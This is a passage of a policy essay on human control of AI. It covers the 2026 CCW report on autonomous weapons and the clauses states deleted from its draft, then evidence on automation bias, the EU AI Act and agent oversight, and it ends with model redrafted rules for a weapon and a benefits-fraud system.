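| Condition | What the December draft contained | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable effects | Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited; testing; no significant self-modification | Any standard for how much testing is enough |
| Tight bounds | Limits on targets, duration, area and engagements | Any figures, or a duty to enforce the limits in hardware or ordinary code |
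| A way to revoke the decision | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or self-deactivation | A duty to watch the area; a timer alone would be enough |
| An identifiable decision-maker | Legal assessment by a human; individual accountability | A duty that the same person understands the weapon, answers for it and can refuse |

Most of these duties were also weak because they were worded as things states "should" do. Stop Killer Robots argued in March 2026 that the lifecycle measures should be legal requirements, and asked the group to delete the wording that presented them as additions to states' legal obligations.

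### What the states adopted

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 countries had agreed. The adopted text lacked several of the clauses that had made the December draft checkable.

The Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21) compared the report in detail with the chair's draft of 5 June in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). That article is the source for all the deletions below that concern use, manufacture, mission parameters and modified weapons. Most of the rest comes from statements by the chair and by Türkiye.

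| Matter | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an autonomous weapon | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | A "combination" of weapons and components "operating together" |
| Central requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Ban on use | Deleted |
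| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Deleted |
| Number of engagements | Among the limits that states should set | Deleted |
| Mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Deleted |
| Legal review of new weapons | States "should" carry it out | Kept, with a "must" in the text on the last afternoon |
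| Review of modified weapons | States "should" carry it out | Deleted |
| Knowledge of the weapon | States should ensure that its capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood" | Its use and expected effects "can be understood" |
| Responsibility and accountability | A section of duties | Measures kept, some in shorter form by 3 September |

The change from "are" to "can be" matters. In den Bosch explained on 3 September, according to a UN transcript, that it is difficult to ensure that people understand something, and he is right. But a commander who has never opened the manual meets the new standard as long as the manual is clear, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone who understands the weapon.

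The clause on mission parameters may have survived until the last few hours. On the final afternoon, Türkiye's delegate still referred to a paragraph on the subject and insisted that it did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a human had authorized. If the magazine's comparison is right, delegates removed or rewrote the paragraph that evening.

### Why the clauses fell

The chair explained why he deleted the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the matter for a future negotiation. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons end up in the wrong hands.

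States argued harder about the ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limit". Its delegate said the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack. The delegate added that a weapon can be used lawfully even if its own effects were not foreseen, since unexpected things happen constantly in war. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had been in the text for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law.

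Israel has a point about surprises, but the draft allowed for them, since the ban applied only where the law requires attackers to anticipate and limit effects. If the United States was right that the clause added nothing, keeping it would have done no harm. The clause was useful in practice because it had reviewers and testers check, before a weapon was sent somewhere, whether its users could predict what it would do there.

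The June draft had added a related duty that does not appear in the December version. It would have required states to make sure that a weapon's operation was sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Delegates from Russia, India and Israel complained that some of these terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham then offered definitions. Traceability, for example, meant recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behavior. Türkiye objected that nobody can demand absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan answered that nobody was demanding absolute predictability.

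Australia, France and Singapore supported a compromise that would have added "adequately" or "sufficiently", so that a weapon would have to be predictable enough to inform the person who decides. According to 한겨레21, none of the four terms is in the final report. Moon Ah-young, who heads the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO and watched the talks in Geneva, told the magazine that their omission weakens the basis for finding out afterwards what went wrong.

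### Whose control?

The order of three words took up much of the final week. The December draft had "human judgement and control", in which "human" describes both nouns. The adopted report has "control and human judgment", in which "human" may describe only judgment.

Pakistan had explained the difference between human judgment and human control in 2025. *Human judgment* means deciding legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. *Human control* is the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. It also includes setting where a weapon operates and for how long. Portugal feared that the new order would separate control from people, and insisted that control must be human.

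Israel supported the change. In another United Nations transcript, its delegate said that people could easily read the old phrase as requiring continuous human control over a running system. In practice, people may exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only part of the controls needed to comply with the law, and that focusing on responsibility at a single point in the lifecycle would miss the rest.

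The United States has preferred "judgment" to "control" for years. In a 2018 working paper for the group, it argued that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the machine recommends could control every function of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment. Wood objects to software that makes decisions for its users for much the same reason. 한겨레21 counts the United States among the states that had "human control" taken out.

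These arguments are the ambitious version of the critique of the loop. Ireland had proposed that people should remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore pointed out that in air defense, nobody can intervene meaningfully when a missile is seconds away, and this objection is hard to answer.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a middle position. Its delegate agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said that it does require people to control the weapon's effects in each attack, which they can do only if they can anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC therefore regarded the specific measures on targets, area, duration and deactivation as minimum requirements rather than options to choose from. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh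 worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional, and that control exercised "indirectly" might become remote and procedural.

The ICRC's argument is stronger. A state that relies on design and planning instead of an operator exercises real control through foresight, fixed mission parameters and new reviews after modifications. Yet Israel, which named design and planning as stages for exercising judgment, also wanted to remove foresight from the ban on unpredictable weapons. A state can reasonably ask for freedom from supervision during an attack or for light duties beforehand, but having both would leave little control.

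### What the text binds anyone to do

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations. Its delegate said so just before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of use. He added that each "must" reflects only duties a state already has, so Türkiye would carry out legal reviews according to its own obligations.

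Türkiye is formally right. The report is not a treaty, and its recommendations describe the elements as "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". But a non-binding text can still influence the law, because rules of customary law arise when states follow a practice and accept it as law. Ukraine's delegate hoped that the paragraph on legal review would help such reviews develop into a standard of international law, even for states outside the protocol. Türkiye was trying to prevent the report from having this effect by denying in advance that it accepted these formulations as settled customary law.

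Russia went further a week later, when states met to prepare the Review Conference. Its delegate saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to decide on the forms of human control, as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but still called the result a solid basis for negotiating a protocol.

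The organizations campaigning for a treaty reached a similar verdict. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticized the report for not reflecting all the progress made but called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Before the final session cut down the group's text, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from it.

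Even the longer drafts did not satisfy these organizations. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second was a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out targets such as a bus carrying soldiers, which is a lawful target only while it carries them and may be full of civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. The December draft had a looser restriction to "military objects", but the chair removed it before the final session.

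Both proposals replace a difficult judgment at the moment of use with a simpler rule at the design stage. Inspectors could check whether a weapon's target list includes people or buses much more easily than they could check whether a commander judged well. But armies would lose some lawful uses of these weapons, and many armies will not accept that.

Human Rights Watch also wants human rights law to apply from the beginning of a weapon's development. It argues that developing and testing AI weapons would probably require mass surveillance, which would violate people's privacy even before the weapons are used. That may be true of a weapon that recognizes individuals, but a tank detector needs no personal data. The group's argument about the end of the lifecycle is stronger. Victims have a right to a remedy, which includes the prosecution of serious violations, and a state can hardly provide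 one if nobody kept the records.

### Companies and networks

Even if every state followed the report, the companies that develop autonomous functions would have few direct obligations under it. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) reached this conclusion after examining the report's consequences for manufacturers on behalf of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank.

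This is normal for international law, which mostly binds states. A state can pass duties on to companies through contracts and national laws. But companies choose much of the training data, know which versions failed, and often write the updates. A state that does not demand this information will review and test a weapon without it. Horan and colleagues call for continuous legal review of materially modified systems, which would restore roughly what the states had just deleted. They also call for stronger technical standards and a structured way for industry and independent experts to contribute to future rules.

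It is also becoming harder to tell where a weapon ends. The lawyer Aurel Sari examines the adopted definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the old wording, a component was part of the weapon only if it was functionally integrated. That would have excluded a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair thought the new wording, "operating together", meant the same, but Sari doubts it because components can operate together much more loosely.

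Modern forces increasingly connect sensors, analytical software and weapons in networks. One drone may spot a vehicle, software elsewhere may classify it, and any of several weapons may attack it, in a combination that changes from hour to hour. The definition also depends on what a system is *capable* of, not on its purpose. Sari concludes that an intelligence system might count as part of a weapon merely because it could feed data to one, and that states might then have to review it under Article 36. He does not think this is necessarily a flaw, but it is unclear whether the states intended it.

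There is good reason to review more than the munition itself. A weapon's internal and external components are linked, so an error in one can cause errors in others (Conn, 2025). If an autonomous weapon took its targets from a database that still listed the Minab school as part of a naval base, even a perfect review of the weapon alone would not protect the school. But no lawyer can review every combination of an army's systems. It would be more practical to approve each weapon for use with a list of data sources, and to require a new review before anyone connects it to any other source.

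The definition also has an exclusion for a "specific group of targets". Before the adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that chooses from a whole category of targets is still within the definition. The salvo of missiles fired at one known line of tanks would presumably fall outside it, while the munition that circles over a road looking for trucks would fall inside. Amoroso and Tamburrini drew almost the same line, but used it to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

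The rules for autonomous weapons also do not cover software that only recommends targets to people, unless it forms part of such a combination. They would therefore not have applied to the strike on the Minab school if, as the American commander said, humans made the final decision.

### The Review Conference

The expert group had recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria had warned that another mandate for discussion alone would not settle the remaining issues, and the ICRC had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2027. When the conference met in November 2026, it extended the work for two years and left open the legal form of the outcome, which could still be a binding protocol or another set of principles. Until an outcome is agreed, states that want more detailed rules have to write their own.

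### One rule, rewritten

Suppose a government has a rule that "a human must be in the loop whenever a weapon uses lethal force", and its army wants to buy the munition that circles over a road and attacks the first matching truck. Taken literally, the rule forbids the munition, because nobody approves the attack on that particular truck. The army may reply that the commander who released the munition was the human in the loop. The dispute is then about what "in the loop" means, which no inspection could settle.

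The government could instead write down what it wants people to do. These duties combine the deleted clauses with the four conditions:

| Duty | Holder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the munition for named targets, terrain, weather and data sources; review it again if any of these changes or if new tests fall outside the approved range | Legal adviser to the defense ministry | A signed review that matches the software version installed |
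| Test every retrained version in each approved condition | Test director from outside the program | Number of trials, failures, and conditions nobody tested |
| Disclose known weaknesses, failed versions and every update | Supplier | Dated notices required by the contract |
| Put the limits on area, time and number of attacks in code that the recognition software cannot alter | Supplier | Results of an independent attempt to break each limit |
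| Set the limits for each mission after a recent look at the area, and cancel the mission if they cannot be met | Commander who releases the munition | Signed order with the map, timer, cap and time of the latest images |
| Watch the area and recall the munition if civilians appear; without a recall link, release it only for an attack within a few minutes | Commander and mission crew | Log of the link, and recall times measured in exercises |
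| Investigate every attack on a wrong target, and suspend the version involved until the cause is known | Inspector outside the chain of command | Report by a fixed date, and a record of what changed |

In the case of the two families on the road, an inspector could have found the violation at two o'clock, when the road was still empty, because the commander had released a munition for up to three hours with no way to recall it. The order and the equipment would be enough to prove this, so nobody would have to decide whether the commander was "in the loop" or guess what he was thinking.

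The list leaves open whether a person should also approve each truck. A government that agrees with Amoroso and Tamburrini can add that duty, assign it to an operator, and ask for a log of what the screen showed, how long the operator took and how many targets they rejected. The old rule would then be one of eight items on the list, and the log would provide a way to check whether the approval was more than a formality.

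Several figures still have to be set, such as how old the latest images may be and how many minutes may pass without a recall link. A government could set them so loosely that the duties restrain nobody, but it would at least have to do so openly within its own ministry, where a lawyer or a successor could challenge the figures.

Other countries would find it much harder to check compliance, because most of the evidence is secret. They have the same problem with the old rule. A foreign observer looking at South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, for example, could not tell which mode it was in.

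## What changes in the rules for civilian AI

Outside war, lawmakers also tend to respond to a risky system by requiring a person to be involved. American nurses, teachers and human resources managers increasingly work with software that recommends how to treat other people. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes keeping a "human-in-the-loop" as a core regulatory response. A typical rule lets a benefits agency use an algorithm if a caseworker makes the final decision. This protects claimants only if caseworkers notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes, and researchers can test whether they do.

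### How much reviewers catch

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 policy documents from around the world with research on how people use algorithms. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means that reviewers can overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information.

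Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works. An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output without looking. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 by ruling in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct about three times as often as they were correct. American judges regularly override software that assesses defendants, but often to detain people it recommended releasing. Explaining the output does not reliably help, and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

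Green also objects that these rules make weak algorithms look safe and leave frontline staff to take the blame, a problem similar to Elish's moral crumple zone. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion" that a person would review.

The survey is not a random sample, and ten of the 41 documents concern two disputed kinds of American risk assessment. Green also cites one study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But newer experiments mostly support his doubts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. All had taken a course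 on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. A random half got sound advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Those with sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. Since the flawed advice had errors in only half the cases, the drop in those cases was presumably about twice as large. Still, the scores would have fallen much further if the physicians had followed every error.

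For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price recount in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). MIDAS sent claimants automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody monitored. If claimants did not answer, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so the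 gap is only a rough measure of what the reviewers contributed. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud decision, but if the reviewers did no better than before, more than four in ten findings would still have been wrong.

### Evidence before adoption

Green concludes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in a written report before using it. Some uses would be banned however accurate the software is, and his candidates include predictive policing and facial recognition by police. For other uses, the agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A well-tested algorithm could largely handle a decision that follows fixed rules. If officials have to balance a prediction against other concerns, they should make the decision themselves and use the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that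 doing so improves the outcome.

An agency that relies on reviewers would also have to test them together with the software. Green suggests testing laypeople first, which is quick and cheap, and then the officials who will do the job. The agency would keep monitoring these officials after it adopts the software, for instance by checking whether their overrides differ by race.

The agency would then publish the report and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved it. Green's proposal is partly modeled on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

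After a failure, critics could then ask why the agency adopted a system whose reviewers had missed so many errors in the trial, as well as whether one caseworker had looked carefully enough. But an agency that wants the software will be tempted to test its best reviewers on easy cases with no backlog, so someone else should design the trial. The trial also has to include caseworkers without the software for comparison, because they make mistakes too.

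### What the person is for

A trial needs a measure of success, and the term "human oversight" does not provide one. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may have. The person may be there to correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, explain the decision, treat the claimant with respect, answer for the result, or slow the process down, and some are there mainly to protect their own jobs.

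These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision needs to understand its basis but does not need to be able to change it. A "liability sponge", who is there to absorb the blame, only needs to be present. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they have in mind, or at least make developers and users state it. If a law does neither, an agency can defend a reviewer as a safeguard against errors even when the reviewer has no power to correct them.

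They also want lawmakers to regulate the human and the machine as one system, and cite American rules for railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples. Designers of automatic train control must account for an operator's limited memory and attention, give adequate warning before the operator must act, and provide timely feedback about what the system did and why. Companies must also document their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare those assumptions with experience.

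A well-designed screen cannot fix bad incentives. Many American states require doctors to consult software that scores a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. The company behind it insists that the score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Crootof and colleagues admit that good rules are harder to write when the aim is to protect rights. People disagree more about what counts as fair than about what counts as a train crash.

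### Tests of reviewing power

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is officially in control but cannot exercise independent judgment. They propose that organizations test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to object, instead of relying on the claim that a human reviews the output. An organization would set a minimum review time for important decisions, give reviewers the original evidence, and decide in advance which failures would make it withdraw the system.

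Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring the average review time per case, how often reviewers override or escalate a recommendation, and how many planted errors they catch. Review times and override rates are easy to collect but, like a long run of approvals, hard to interpret. Planted errors come closest to measuring whether reviewers would catch real ones, but they test only the kinds of error that someone thought of planting, and reviewers may learn to recognize them. Kasneci and Kasneci have not tried these measures, but an agency could do so at little cost.

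Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act requires human oversight and imposes other duties that cover most of an AI system's lifecycle. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it professionally.

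Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider builds in some oversight measures, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

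A provider cannot guarantee all of this, because a caseworker's manager may forbid using the stop button. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Crootof and colleagues had criticized the 2021 draft because users only had to follow the provider's instructions on oversight, which left nobody responsible for the human and the machine together. The adopted Act gives deployers their own duty, but it still splits responsibility for that combination between providers and deployers.

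Oversight also depends on several other duties:

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle | If a public body, assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing | Ensure that input data are relevant, where it controls them |
| Information | Supply instructions that state accuracy, limitations and oversight measures | Follow the instructions, and tell people when the system helps decide about them |
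| Records | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Organization | Run a quality management system | Assign and support overseers |
| After release | Collect data on performance, correct faults, report serious incidents | Monitor use, report risks and suspend use if necessary |

A caseworker may suspect that the software has wrongly flagged a claimant with irregular income. To be confident enough to reject the flag, she may need to know that the software performs poorly on such people. She will know this only if the provider tested the software on them, recognized the risk and described it in the instructions. The logs can help her find out which records led to the flag. If she notices a pattern, the agency must report it to the provider, and the provider must have a process for turning complaints into corrections. Without these things, she would have the same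 place in the loop but could do much less for the claimant.

The Act does not expressly require anyone to test whether reviewers catch errors, though Green would make such a test a condition of adoption. Its requirement about automation bias is also weak, because knowing about a bias does not remove it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

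The Act does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Software that only an army uses to find rocket launchers is therefore exempt, but if a police force also used it to look for suspects, the police might have to comply. The EU therefore has detailed lifecycle rules for civilian systems, while the CCW report on autonomous weapons is not binding.

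The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was to let companies have the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

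### Agents that take many steps

A caseworker who checks a fraud score has one output to examine, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps on the same case. It might look up a claimant's bank and employment records, infer undeclared income, calculate the debt, write the letter and schedule deductions from wages. If it confuses two people with the same name when it looks up the records, every later step may follow correctly from that mistake, and a caseworker who approves the steps one by one could find nothing wrong with the later ones.

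If the agent takes 40 steps per case, with an independent 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake in a case is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 percent. At 200 cases a day, a caseworker approving every step would have 8,000 steps to approve, or 3.6 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that users of agents already face this kind of overload. Users have to judge whether each action is accurate and safe while pursuing their own task, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and messages faster than they can read them. After many requests for permission, they develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Checking only the final result is not enough, because some errors do not show there and some actions are hard to reverse. Testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions either, because people use agents to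 avoid giving step-by-step instructions. Agents therefore weaken both control at the moment of use and some forms of earlier control.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that long use of such systems erodes the skills reviewers need, and that poor oversight may then feed back into the training of later models. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and displays that help users regain an overview. They want deployers to train staff to recognize fatigue, rotate them and give them work that maintains their expertise. The paper presents a position, not an experiment, and some of its evidence about agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts.

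Better reviewers will not be enough if the agent can do anything its account allows. Kasneci and Kasneci would let the model propose actions but have separate software decide which to allow. The agency could let the agent read permitted records on its own, require a caseworker to confirm each letter, and block deductions until an official had checked the claimant's identity against another source. The caseworker would then make a few important decisions per case instead of 40 small ones. Testers would also have to examine whole sequences of actions, because each action can look harmless by itself.

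*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) calls rules of this kind "action control", as opposed to control over access to data. It also proposes a record that runs from the source data to the effects of an action, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. In the case of the two claimants with the same name, an investigator could use such a record to find the lookup where the mistake began.

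Agents also blur the AI Act's division of duties between providers and deployers. An agency that uses a general-purpose agent to reclaim benefits may become the provider, because it has given the agent a high-risk purpose. It would then have to do the testing and risk management it may have expected the developer to do.

### Paperwork, and the right to a person

Lifecycle duties can become as much of a formality as review by someone who approves everything. Someone can copy last year's risk assessment, and a complete file may describe tests that have little to do with the agency's real cases. Under the AI Act, providers assess their own compliance for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for public benefits.

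Providers may also influence the standards against which they assess themselves. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that they increasingly set these standards in place of regulators. The first standard supporting the AI Act, on quality management, was officially cited in October 2026, and a draft on testing for bias opened for public comment the same month. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, warns that limited transparency and oversight leave companies considerable power over what counts as fair. In November, the EU's ombudswoman asked the European Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

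Documents may not show who makes the decisions. In a small study of AI development, Suksakul and colleagues found that authority shifted with people's expertise and their confidence in the output, often beyond their formal roles. An agency could therefore name a trained overseer in its file while staff defer to the engineer who understands the software.

The reply is a good reason to check results as well as documents. An auditor who plants errors, or reopens 200 closed cases and counts the false accusations, does not have to rely on the documents. Liability would give companies another reason to take the earlier work seriously. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contracts and current liability rules distance the organizations that create AI products from the harm those products cause. It proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it who make the design choices.

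A second reply is that a person whose benefits an agency stops may be owed a human who will listen and can reverse the decision, however good the system is on average. Better audits cannot answer this. Crootof and colleagues describe a strong version of this view, in which having a human decide is itself a form of respect, and a weak version, in which the human matters because people can explain their circumstances to someone or contest the result. The GDPR already gives people a right to human intervention after certain solely automated decisions, and the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems.

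Green is skeptical of review after the fact because it burdens people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to appeal, and because it may come too late. This objection is convincing, and it suggests that agencies should wait for the review before they take any money. Green also doubts that reviewers will improve on the algorithm. That objection is weaker for appeals, because much of his evidence concerns people who judge a prediction from the information in front of them. On appeal, the claimant can supply a fact that the software never had, such as proof that the undeclared wages belong to someone else with the same name. An official can understand that proof without being better than the software at predicting fraud.

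### A rule for a benefits-fraud system

Suppose the law now provides that "a caseworker must review every fraud finding before the agency acts on it". An agency could comply by giving one tired caseworker a list of names and a button. A redrafted rule might look like this:

1. *Purpose.* Caseworkers review flags in order to correct factual errors and to consider circumstances that the software does not know.
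2. *Adoption.* The agency may use the software only after an independent trial shows that its caseworkers accuse fewer innocent people with the software than without it, while finding at least as much fraud. The agency publishes the results, and a committee of the legislature must approve the use.
3. *Supplier.* The supplier discloses error rates for different groups of claimants, known gaps in the data, and every update. The agency repeats the trial after any update that substantially changes whom the software flags.
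4. *Time.* The agency may not send caseworkers more flags than they can review at 45 minutes each.
5. *Evidence.* Caseworkers see the original records and write down a provisional view before they see the software's score.
6. *Authority.* A caseworker may close a case without a supervisor's consent. The agency may not reward or punish caseworkers for the number of frauds they confirm.
7. *Checks.* Every quarter, an outside auditor adds 60 invented cases with known errors to the queue. If caseworkers miss more than six, the agency stops issuing fraud findings based on flags until it has found and fixed the cause.
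8. *Appeal.* The claimant receives the reasons and the evidence, and may speak to a second official who can reverse the finding. Failure to answer a letter does not prove fraud. The agency takes no money until the time for appeal has passed or the appeal is over.
9. *Responsibility.* The head of the agency publishes the rate of false findings each year and has the power to withdraw the software.

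Items 4 to 6 keep the old rule and give the caseworker the means to carry it out. Item 4 also ties the alarm threshold to the time available for review. Four caseworkers with 120 hours each per month have 480 hours for reviews, enough for 640 flags. A manager who wants a threshold that produces 1,280 flags has to find four more caseworkers first.

The provisional view in item 5 comes from research that Green cites, in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The number in item 7 is a compromise. Six misses out of 60 is an observed miss rate of 10 percent, which a legislature might find too high. Even if caseworkers caught all 60 errors, the auditor could only conclude that they miss fewer than about 5 percent of errors of the kinds planted.

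MIDAS would probably have failed at item 2, since even a trial on a few dozen old cases should have revealed an error rate near 93 percent. If it had passed, item 8 would have prevented the agency from taking someone's wages for not answering a questionnaire.

The 45-minute reviews this rule requires cost money, and a real fraudster may spend what the agency wants back while an appeal is pending. The legislature could allow an exception for organized fraud that uses stolen names. The agency could then freeze a payment at once if it had checked the identity with the real person, but it would still have to wait in all other cases.
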